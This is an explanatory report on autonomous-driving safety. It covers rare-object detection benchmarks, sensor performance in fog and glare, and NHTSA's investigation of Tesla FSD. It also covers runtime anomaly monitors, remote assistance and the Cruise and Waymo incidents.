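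To find out where the improvement came from, Yang and colleagues replaced OWL with an image detector trained only on driving images. The score for common classes hardly changed, but the score for the rarest fell from 27.6 to 12.2. This is good evidence that broad pretraining helps with rare objects. But FOMO-3D is too slow to run in real time, so Yang and colleagues suggest using it to label recordings or train smaller models.

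A child labelled as an adult counts as a missed child, so a score of 29.8 does not mean that the detector overlooks 70% of children. A lidar-only detector made this mistake in one of the paper's examples. The car would still avoid the child's current position, but it might not allow for the child suddenly running into the road.

All these classes appeared in the training data. Tests with entirely new objects are less common, and the survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) calls formal methods for them underexplored in 3D datasets. The OpenAD benchmark from 2024 is an early example. It contains 2,000 scenes and 206 categories of unusual object. Xia and colleagues trained detectors on nuScenes and measured what share of objects they found, both in nuScenes scenes and in scenes from the other four datasets:

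| Detector | Familiar categories, nuScenes | Familiar categories, other datasets | New categories, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseBEV (cameras) | 61.4% | 7.1% | 0% |
| BEVFusion (cameras and lidar) | 59.9% | 20.6% | 0% |
| OpenAD-Y (pretrained image model and lidar) | 30.0% | 25.9% | 12.7% |
| OpenAD-Y combined with BEVFusion | 62.7% | 35.6% | 12.1% |

The zeros overstate the failure because a detection counted only if its name was also right, and a detector with a fixed list of ten names cannot output "manhole cover". The detector may have drawn a box around the object and called it something else. The fall in the middle column is more worrying because the categories were familiar. The scenes came from other places and sensor arrangements, and SparseBEV found only about a ninth as many of the objects.

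The detectors with a pretrained image model found some of the new objects, but still missed or misnamed seven out of eight. Xia and colleagues report that these detectors often detected irrelevant things, such as the sky, or drew several boxes around parts of one object. Combining the two types of detector kept the strength of each.

### Can large models recognise a dangerous event?

Some hazards involve ordinary objects behaving in unusual ways, so a detector has to follow events as well as find objects. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that answer questions about video. Its benchmark, DashBench, contains 1,709 dashcam clips of rare events in 88 categories, including near misses and hazards without a collision. Each model received 16 images from a clip. Another language model judged whether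 the answer identified the right event, its cause and the road users responsible, and its judgments closely matched those of humans.

OpenAI's GPT-5, which achieved the best result, said yes for 98% of the clips when asked whether they showed anything unusual or dangerous, but its explanation was right for only 47%. Every clip contained such an event, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%, and the test doesn't measure how often the models would raise false alarms on ordinary roads. When Manalu and colleagues asked only for a description of the scene, GPT-5 mentioned the right event in 31% of clips. A car faces a similar task, since nobody tells it when to look for a hazard.

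The models missed hazards, reported vehicles that were not there and described collisions as near misses. In one example from *RiskCueBench* (2026), another benchmark, a car skids on snow, but Google's Gemini describes a routine junction with a yellow taxi.

Larger models did only slightly better on DashBench. The smallest version of Qwen3-VL averaged 18% across the five questions, and the largest, with about 29 times as many parameters, averaged 21%. Seven models with extra training on driving data did worse, averaging 10% at best. On a subset of clips, GPT-5's average rose from 34% to 38% when it was shown only the part containing the event, so a shortage of relevant images explains little of the low scores.

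GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, and newer ones might do better. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had four newer models steer a real Toyota Corolla slowly round cones in a car park. Only GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past halfway. However, the course tested basic driving with slow responses, not the recognition of rare hazards.

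### "Just an edge case"

Koopman argues that rare events matter because severe crashes are themselves rare, and he objects when companies and their supporters excuse a robotaxi's mistake as a rare "edge case". He also argues that rare events have a "heavy tail", meaning that each kind is very unlikely, but there are so many kinds that the car keeps encountering new ones.

Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every 10,000 miles on average. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, each occurs about once in a million miles, so a company that drives 10 million miles sees each kind about ten times and can train the car for nearly all of them. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurs about once in a billion miles, and the same 10 million miles contain about 1,000 surprises, nearly all of different kinds. Even if the company trains the car for all of them, it has covered only 1%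 of the kinds, and the car still meets an untrained surprise about every 10,100 miles.

Nobody knows how heavy the tail is. The calculation also ignores that training on one kind of surprise may help with similar ones. Koopman expects that training alone will not solve the problem in the foreseeable future. He thinks companies should ask whether they can cover enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable.

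Koopman counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, even if people meet it every day. Winter coats, for example, are an edge case for a system trained only in summer. Bogdoll (2025) found some support for this view in *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*. He compared two models that had learned the same task in different ways and looked for disagreements, since at least one model had to be wrong whenever they disagreed. Most of the failures he found this way occurred in seemingly normal situations.

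Koopman goes further and says that any mistake by the car, unless an equipment defect caused it, is by definition an edge case that training did not cover well enough. This seems too broad. More recordings of people pushing bicycles might have made the car's labels more consistent in Tempe, but Uber's engineers had also written software that ignored an object's history whenever its label changed, and they had to correct that in the code.

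## What happens when glare, fog or dust blinds the sensors?

Training perception software on foggy recordings can help it recognise objects in fog. It does not help when the fog scatters so much light that no information about an object reaches the sensor.

### Light, laser pulses and radio waves

Fog consists of tiny water droplets, often about a hundredth of a millimetre across. They scatter light from an object away from the camera and scatter other light into it, which lays a grey veil over the picture. The contrast between an object and its background shrinks with distance *d*:

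*C* = *C*₀ × exp(−*kd*),

where *C*₀ is the contrast at close range and *k* measures how thick the fog is. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left, so *k* is roughly 3 divided by the visibility.

A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, out and back, which doubles the exponent. For a visibility of 100 m, the formula gives:

| Distance to object | Contrast left for a camera | Share of the lidar echo that gets through |
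|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 55% | 30% |
| 40 m | 30% | 9% |
| 80 m | 9% | 0.8% |

A car at 63 mph needs about 80 m to stop. Fog clearly weakens both sensors, although the two columns are not directly comparable because a lidar receiver can pick up very faint echoes. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* is wrong about lidar in fog when it claims that poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. Droplets close to the sensor also reflect part of each pulse, and the software may mistake these early echoes for an object.

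Fog and rain affect radar far less. Car radar typically uses waves about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so they pass through fog almost unaffected. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, and very heavy rain might weaken the signal by a third over the round trip to a vehicle 100 m away. But the echo from a vehicle weakens with the fourth power of distance, so losing a third of it shortens the radar's range by only about a tenth. Wet snow on the radar's cover can interfere with the signal more than falling snow does.

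Airborne dust affects cameras and lidar much as fog does, but it can appear within a second, for example when a lorry runs onto a dirt shoulder. A thick cloud may also reflect enough laser light to look like a solid object to the lidar.

Each camera pixel measures the light that reaches it, up to a maximum. Glare from a low sun can push many pixels to that maximum, and a vehicle in front of the sun then disappears from the image because these pixels all give the same reading. Dust on the windscreen spreads some of the sunlight over the rest of the image. Sunlight hardly affects radar, and it affects lidar less than cameras because the lidar receiver filters out most light that differs in colour from its laser.

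### When a second sensor helps

Sensor fusion combines measurements from several sensors into one description of the road. It helps less if the sensors fail at the same time, as subsystems trained on similar recordings may.

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one vehicle in 1,000 in clear weather and half of all vehicles in dense fog, and 1% of vehicles appear in dense fog. Both sensors then miss the same vehicle about once in 400, because most misses happen in fog, where both miss a quarter of all vehicles even if their failures there are independent. Each sensor misses about 0.6% of vehicles overall, so if their failures were independent across all weather, both would miss the same vehicle only about once in 28,000.

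Adding a radar that misses 5% of vehicles in any weather lowers the combined miss rate to one in 8,000. The radar is much worse than either of the other sensors on a clear day, but it helps because fog does not make it fail.

The car gets this benefit only if it acts on the radar when the other two sensors show an empty road. Engineers might instead require two of the three sensors to agree, which prevents many false alarms in clear weather. In fog, the same rule can make the car ignore an obstacle that the radar detects, because the two blinded sensors miss it.

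The software therefore needs to know how far to trust each sensor at a given moment. A standard way to combine two distance measurements *x*₁ and *x*₂, with typical errors *s*₁ and *s*₂, is

*x* = (*x*₁ / *s*₁² + *x*₂ / *s*₂²) / (1 / *s*₁² + 1 / *s*₂²).

Suppose a radar puts the vehicle ahead at 50 m, with a typical error of 1 m, and a camera looking through dust puts it at 70 m. If the software still assumes the camera's clear-weather error of 2 m, its combined estimate is 54 m. That is 4 m too far, equal to the margin by which the robotaxi stopped short of the fallen box. If the software instead used the camera's actual error in dust, 20 m, its estimate would be 50.05 m.

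Many fusion systems learn how much to rely on each sensor by training on recordings instead of using a formula. If nearly all of the recordings show clear weather, the network may not learn to rely less on the camera in dust.

Radar makes its own mistakes. If a radar can separate directions only to within 2 degrees, its uncertainty at 80 m is nearly 3 m, most of the width of a lane. A car parked on the shoulder or a metal sign above the road may seem to be in the way, and a self-driving car that always acted on its radar would brake for both.

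### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

A car with only cameras has no other type of sensor to fall back on, so its software has to detect when the cameras become unreliable. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) has a degradation detection system that is meant to warn the driver when this happens. Supervised FSD is driver assistance, so the driver remains responsible.

NHTSA has been investigating FSD in poor visibility since 17 October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024), which opened the first stage of the investigation, PE24031, lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla hit and killed a pedestrian.

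On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The new opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, which is the number of cars with FSD. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

NHTSA has not determined that FSD has a defect, and its documents call the problem an "alleged defect". The agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, but it can also close the case at that point (Electrek, 2026).

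NHTSA first looked at whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility, but since 2024 it has narrowed its focus to whether the system detects the problem and warns the driver in time. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA does not specify how many of these additional crashes are among the nine.

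Tesla has changed the detection system since the fatal crash on 28 November 2023. It filed the required crash report seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it. NHTSA is concerned about the updated system as well as the original.

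The count of nine crashes may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Calculating a crash rate would also require knowing how many miles FSD drove in fog, dust and glare, and comparing that rate with human drivers would require knowing how often they crash in the same conditions.

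### Why a timely warning is hard

At 65 mph, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to notice a warning, look up and start braking travels 73 m in that time and another 70 m while braking at 6 m/s². If visibility is 100 m, a warning that comes when the vehicle ahead first appears is too late, so the system has to react to the fog itself.

An attentive driver can see fog without a warning from the car, but cannot easily judge how well the cameras are working, since they sit in different places from the driver's eyes and glare may strike them at a different angle. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, raises the possibility that the drivers in the nine crashes did not know that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they had to intervene.

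A more sensitive detector would warn earlier but also raise more false alarms. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving. Over 100,000 minutes, a detector that catches 95% of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others will produce 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones. Drivers would soon learn to ignore it. If engineers raise the threshold until only 0.1% of clear minutes trigger an alarm, false warnings fall to about 100, but the detector might catch only 60 of the 100 dangerous minutes.

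NHTSA has asked Tesla for the figures behind this trade-off. It wants the number of correct and false detections for two versions of the system, the thresholds Tesla chose, and the number of training examples that show fog, glare or airborne dust. A detector trained on few examples of dust could miss dust for the same reason a perception network misses a rare object. NHTSA also wants details of every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, including any resulting loss of correct detections.

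In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The change makes false alerts less annoying, but a driver looking away from the screen may miss a real one.

The warning also only helps if the driver is ready to act. Tesla monitors the driver with a cabin camera, but Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that, according to Tesla's owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate if sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. People wear sunglasses when the sun is low, which is also when glare is most likely to blind the road-facing cameras.

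### The July 2026 request and what followed

One of the 24 requests in NHTSA's letter of 2 July concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and asks for all related messages, test records and safety assessments. The letter does not describe the document's contents, and the title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

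NHTSA also lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about FSD's struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". Such claims matter to the investigation because a driver who believes them has less reason to take over when fog appears.

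Tesla had until 12 August to answer NHTSA's requests or face penalties of up to $27,874 a day. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and changes to the detection system (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). After a crash on 13 October, Digital Trends reported that the investigation was still open, with no defect finding or recall.

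On 21 November, Tesla began giving FSD version 15 to early-access users. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes, which mention better speed handling in bad weather, driver monitoring that works more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, and less strict monitoring in the faster driving modes. Tesla reports a 25-fold improvement in its rate of critical interventions, but does not explain in the notes how it measured this or say whether it tested the software in fog, dust or glare.

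Outsiders can check very little of this because Tesla has asked for confidentiality several times. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) shows that one of Tesla's answers has no public version. In December 2025, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked for confidentiality for data on 22 reported incidents. Companies often keep design details confidential, and NHTSA can still read the answers, but independent researchers cannot test Tesla's explanation of a crash without the data.

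### Are cameras enough?

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. The first of two reasons Jalopnik quotes from Musk is that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning it added more errors than information. This is plausible in clear weather, because radar is poor at locating objects from side to side. But as the fusion example above shows, it may not hold in fog, where a sensor that is usually worse can be the only one still working.

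Musk's second reason is that humans drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be able to drive too. This is a good argument that cameras can support driving at a human level. But humans also crash in fog and low sun, even though they can lower a visor or move their heads. A company that claims its cars are safer than human drivers has reason to want sensors that outperform human eyes.

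Tesla's more technical answer is to process the camera's raw photon counts. Suppose each pixel in a bright part of the picture counts about 10,000 photons, or particles of light. Photons arrive at random, so each count typically varies by the square root of that number, about 100. If a vehicle makes these pixels darker by 40 photons, the difference is too small to distinguish from noise in any single pixel. Averaging 100 pixels reduces the noise to about 10, so the vehicle stands out clearly. Ordinary image processing, which aims to make pictures look good to people, might turn every count above 8,000 into plain white and erase the vehicle. A network that receives the raw counts could still find it.

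According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage, Tesla said during an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. That is a strong claim, because once the sun has filled a pixel to its maximum, even the raw count contains no trace of a vehicle. Raw counts should help somewhat in fog. If they let the software detect objects at half the contrast it needed before, its range grows by about 23 m when visibility is 100 m. Beyond that range, contrast keeps falling exponentially with distance.

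Those who favour several types of sensor, as Waymo does with its cameras, lidars and radars, rely on the argument about independent failures. Musk may partly agree. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage, says he conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar with vision would beat vision alone, but thought no satisfactory radar was available. If this second-hand account is accurate, the dispute is partly about whether today's radars are good enough.

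A camera-only car can also compensate by slowing down. With the same response time and braking as in the earlier examples, a car that reliably detects a stopped vehicle at 60 m can safely drive at up to 54 mph. If fog cuts the detection distance to 30 m, the limit falls to 36 mph. The car would be slower in fog than one with good radar, and a faster driver might hit it from behind, but it can avoid hitting anything it approaches. To do this, it has to estimate accurately how far it can detect objects, and NHTSA doubts that FSD can.

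NHTSA has requested some of the evidence that could settle the matter. It asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures their relative speed. It also asks whether photon counting would have improved detection in each of the crashes, and requests any poor-visibility tests from before and after the 2021 change. The software has changed so much since then, however, that a simple before-and-after comparison would be weak evidence about radar.

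A better test would put cameras, a modern radar and lidar on the same car and record foggy, dusty and sunlit roads. Engineers could then train one network on the raw camera counts and another on all the sensors, and tune both to the same rate of false braking in clear weather. If the camera-only network still detected stopped vehicles from as far away as the other network did, Tesla would be right that the other sensors add nothing useful. If it fell behind only in fog so thick that the car should crawl anyway, the extra sensors would mainly let the car drive faster. But if it missed vehicles at distances where it still rated the road clear with high confidence, slowing down would not solve the problem, because nothing would trigger it.

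Tesla must now also deal with poor visibility in cars that have no driver to warn. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September. Tesla's guide for emergency services lists moderate rain, fog and snow among the car's operating conditions, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. EA26002 covers only FSD's beta and supervised versions, in which a driver can still take over.

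## Can the car tell that a scene is unfamiliar, and what can it do then?

Fog washes out the whole image, and software can measure that effect. But an unfamiliar object may appear in a sharp image, and the perception software may give it a familiar label with high confidence. To catch such cases, engineers add a runtime monitor, a program that checks the driving system while it operates.

Most monitors calculate a score for each input and compare it with a threshold. In Schmidt and colleagues' notation, an input *x* is familiar if its score *δ*(*x*) is at least the threshold *λ*, and out-of-distribution if the score is lower. These monitors differ mainly in how they calculate the score.

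### Ways to score a scene

The simplest score is the classifier's highest probability. If the classifier gives 34% to "car" and 33% each to "pedestrian" and "cyclist", the monitor raises an alarm. But this fails when the classifier gives a high probability to the wrong label, as when a classifier based on width rated the tree trunk as almost certainly a car.

Schmidt and colleagues instead use networks that estimate how much evidence they have for each class. The uncertainty is

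*u* = *K* / (*κ*₁ + *κ*₂ + … + *κ*ₖ),

where *K* is the number of classes and each *κ* grows with the evidence for one class. Suppose there are three classes, and *κ* is 1 for a class with no evidence. An object that resembles nothing in the training data should get 1, 1 and 1, so *u* = 1. An object that resembles all three classes equally might get 10, 10 and 10, so *u* = 0.1. Ordinary probabilities would be one third each in both cases. The network still has to learn these values from its training data, so it may report evidence that does not exist.

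Another method measures how far an object is from the training examples. Before a network chooses a label, it converts the image into a row of internal numbers, or features. Engineers record the average and the spread of each feature for each class. For a new object, the monitor calculates the distance to every class and keeps the smallest. If the features vary independently, the distance to one class is

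*D* = √[ ((*x*₁ − *μ*₁) / *σ*₁)² + ((*x*₂ − *μ*₂) / *σ*₂)² + … ],

where *x* is the object's value for a feature, *μ* the class average and *σ* the standard deviation. The full version, called the Mahalanobis distance, also allows for features that vary together.

Suppose the only feature is width, and cars average 1.8 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The 5 m trunk is 32 standard deviations from the average car and even further from the average pedestrian, so the monitor flags it. However, a sofa 1.8 m wide would look like an average car. Real networks use hundreds of features, but training keeps those that help separate the known classes, and these may not distinguish a new object from them.

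Engineers can also train several networks from different random starting values and compare their answers. Training pushes the networks towards the same answer on familiar scenes but does little to constrain their answers on other scenes, so disagreement suggests that a scene is unfamiliar. The networks may still agree on a wrong answer, particularly if they learned from the same recordings, and running several takes more computing power. Bogdoll used disagreement between two models to find failures and also trained a world model on unlabelled camera and lidar recordings. A world model learns how scenes normally develop, so a large gap between its prediction and the sensor data can reveal an anomaly.

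A car can cross-check its sensors without identifying the object in front of it. If lidar detects points above a patch of road that the camera software classifies as empty, one of the two must be wrong. The check may not show which, and steam from a manhole could trigger the same alarm as a concrete block.

Vision-language models can compare parts of an image with phrases such as "road" or "car" and flag any part that matches none of them. They can also describe a scene in words, but in the DashBench test even GPT-5 usually missed the hazard unless prompted to look for one.

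### Results on road-anomaly benchmarks

Researchers usually test these methods on single images in which people have marked the pixels of odd objects. Fishyscapes, a well-known benchmark, has one part with objects pasted into street scenes and another with real objects lying on roads. *OoDDINO* (2025) lists results for both. In the table, "false alarms" is the share of ordinary pixels that a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the pixels in odd objects. Average precision runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

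| Method | False alarms, pasted objects | Average precision, pasted objects | False alarms, real objects | Average precision, real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 23.3% | 26.8 | 10.4% | 40.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 11.7% | 27.4 | 11.2% | 56.6 |
| SML (rescaled class scores) | 12.1% | 66.7 | 33.5% | 22.7 |
| RPL (trained with odd objects) | 0.9% | 92.5 | 2.5% | 70.6 |

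SML detects pasted objects much better than plain class probability does, but it is clearly worse on real ones, so a good result on artificial anomalies may not carry over to the road. RPL does best on both, but it is trained on images with odd objects added, so it may do worse on objects unlike the added ones.

Newer methods use vision-language models to reduce this dependence. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines CLIP, a model that links images and words, with a filter based on where an anomaly lies in the picture. The method needs no retraining or examples of odd objects. On the general part of the benchmark SegmentMeIfYouCan, it reached an average precision of 92.8 with 2.9% false alarms. On small road obstacles, its average precision was 4.7 points higher than that of Maskomaly, an earlier method, though a version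 of RPL remained the best overall. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a 6.4-point gain over the detector it builds on for the general part of SegmentMeIfYouCan, and 2.3% false alarms on Fishyscapes images with pasted-in objects.

Those rates are still high for a car. In a two-million-pixel image, 2.5% is 50,000 pixels, so the software would have to ignore scattered alarms and react only to larger clusters. The test images also make the task look easier than it is, because most of them contain an odd object.

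### About 5,300 false alarms for each real one

Unfamiliar scenes are rare on the road. Suppose one scene in 100,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor detects 95% of unfamiliar scenes but also raises false alarms in 5% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 scenes, it will produce an average of 0.95 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, or roughly 5,300 false alarms for each correct one.

If each scene lasts ten seconds, 100,000 scenes take 278 hours of driving, and a false alarm occurs every 200 seconds. A car that stopped for one minute each time would stand still for 18 minutes for every hour of driving.

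An alarm raises the probability that a scene is unfamiliar 19-fold, but only from 0.001% to 0.019%. To get one false alarm per correct one, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.001%. They could also add a second monitor with the same error rates and have the car react only when both raise an alarm. If the two monitors' mistakes were unrelated, this would greatly reduce false alarms, to about 280 per correct one, and the pair would catch 90% of unfamiliar scenes. In practice, the same odd shadow might trigger both monitors, which would make false alarms more common than this estimate.

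Tesla's visibility warnings involve a similar trade-off, but poor visibility is far more common than one scene in 100,000. With a signal this weak, the car can respond mildly to every alarm, but it needs stronger evidence before doing anything drastic.

### Unfamiliar scenes and dangerous ones

Most unfamiliar scenes are probably harmless, and many dangerous ones are familiar. Schmidt and colleagues' comparison of definitions separates the two properties:

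| | Little danger of a collision | High danger of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from the training data | "Novel": a parade float parked in a side street | "Anomalous": a mattress sliding off a lorry |
| Present in the training data | Ordinary traffic | "Risky": a child who may step out from behind a van |

In these illustrative examples, a perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would raise an alarm for the float and the mattress but not for the child. To decide whether an alarm matters, the planner also needs information about whether the object is in or near the car's path and how it might move. The filter in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* partly meets this need, since an odd object on the road matters more than one on a roof.

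Benchmarks of unfamiliarity can therefore leave out some of the most important hazards. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that Fishyscapes excludes images in which the anomaly was a bicycle or a child. This makes sense for a test of unknown objects, because the networks are already trained to recognize these classes. But a high score on Fishyscapes does not show how well a monitor protects children.

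### Slowing down and keeping away

Zheng and colleagues distinguish safety filters, which let the trip continue, from fail-safe responses, which end it. Safety filters suit a monitor that raises many false alarms.

Slowing down is the least disruptive response. In the example of the fallen box, driving at 30 mph instead of 40 would have cut the stopping distance from 36 m to 22 m. The perception software also gets more time to collect measurements before the car reaches the object. However, a driver following too closely may hit the car from behind, especially if the car slows for something other drivers don't consider a hazard. And if the software never detects the object, the car will still hit it, though at a lower speed.

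The planner can also leave more room around uncertain objects, as in contingency planning. This works well on a wide road, but on a street with 3 m of free width, a car 2 m wide has only half a metre on each side. If the planner raises its minimum margin to 0.7 m, no valid path remains and the car has to stop. Moving away from one hazard may also bring the car closer to another, such as a cyclist on its other side.

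### Asking a remote worker

A remote worker sees the car's camera images and answers questions the car sends, such as whether a road is closed. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven American operators in February 2026, describes the answers as approvals or clarifications. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) quotes Waymo saying its workers "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". Only a special response team in the United States could move a stopped car. That team also deals with the police after crashes and arranges towing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half of Waymo's remote workers are in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest are in the Philippines.

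These workers cannot react quickly enough to stop the car in an emergency. At 40 mph, a car travels 179 m in the ten seconds that a person might need to look at the images, understand the question and answer. The car must stay safe on its own until then, so remote advice is most useful when the car is stationary or moving slowly. Any delay in the connection also means that the workers see out-of-date images. Senator Markey's office found that this delay varied across the companies, and that each company seemed to set its own safe limit.

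A worker can also give bad advice. Every company told the senator that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office says an NTSB investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this. A car that asked for help because it misunderstood the scene may also be unable to recognise bad advice.

The remote workers also could not handle an alarm every 200 seconds from each car. Waymo (2026) said that about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If all 3,000 cars were driving and each passed on 18 false alarms an hour, each worker would receive a request about every five seconds. Remote assistance therefore depends on cars sending requests rarely and not all at once.

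### Pulling over: the Cruise collision

If the car cannot continue, it seeks a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the SAE standard defines this only as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available, and reaching that state can itself be dangerous.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. The robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane, because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down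 for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

Oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in the Nissan's lane. The robotaxi's predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but its planner checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. She landed about 6.5 m in front of the robotaxi, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. If it had braked at that moment, it would have narrowly avoided her, but it did not send a braking command until 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

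Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, including a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. What the robotaxi did next was much harder to defend:

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software wrongly registers a collision with the side of the car |
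| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop, with the woman underneath |
| 1.83 | The car sets off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body resists the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote workers connect and see the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her for about 6 m at up to 7.7 mph, and the investigation found that it might have continued for as much as 30 m. Exponent traced this to two errors. First, the software had an inaccurate position for her at the moment of impact and registered a side collision instead of a frontal one. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed put, but its programmed response to a side collision was to stop in the outermost lane. Second, a lane edge was mislabelled in the car's map, so the software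 rejected the spot and kept going, even though the car was already in the outermost lane.

The car's own body hid the woman from its lidar, but one camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. A check that compared the speeds of the car's wheels finally stopped it, without needing to recognize a person. Such a monitor can detect a situation that engineers never imagined, but here it stopped the car only after the car had caused further injury.

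The remote workers could not have prevented the dragging, because the car started moving again 0.05 seconds after it stopped, without waiting for advice. Koopman recommends a short wait for remote assistance after any detected collision. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. His proposal avoids most of the base-rate problem, because collisions are much rarer than false alarms about unfamiliar scenes. Waiting could be dangerous in a fast motorway lane, but this car was on a city street with a 25 mph speed limit.

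Koopman also found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, but a bystander did. When rescuers arrived, they used the car's communication system to ask the remote workers to keep the car still.

Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had not disclosed it when they met the day after the crash, and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show officials the full video, that poor internet connections had probably interfered, and that staff had failed to point out the dragging. It found no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead officials, but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November, and its chief executive resigned.

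### Stopping: the San Francisco power cut

The Cruise car moved when it should have stayed where it was, but many Waymo cars in San Francisco had the opposite problem on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and switched off traffic lights over a wide area. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks also failed.

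A dark traffic light was not a new situation for the cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat such junctions as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the post does not give the number of crossings that needed help. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the early stages of the outage went fairly smoothly. As it continued into the evening, more cars asked for confirmation, and the requests piled up.

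A staff large enough to help cars that run into trouble independently can be too small when one event affects them all. If 70 workers each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 140 a minute. They can keep up with 130 requests a minute, but at 200 the queue grows by 60 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits more than four minutes. Each waiting car may also block others, which creates more confusing scenes and more requests.

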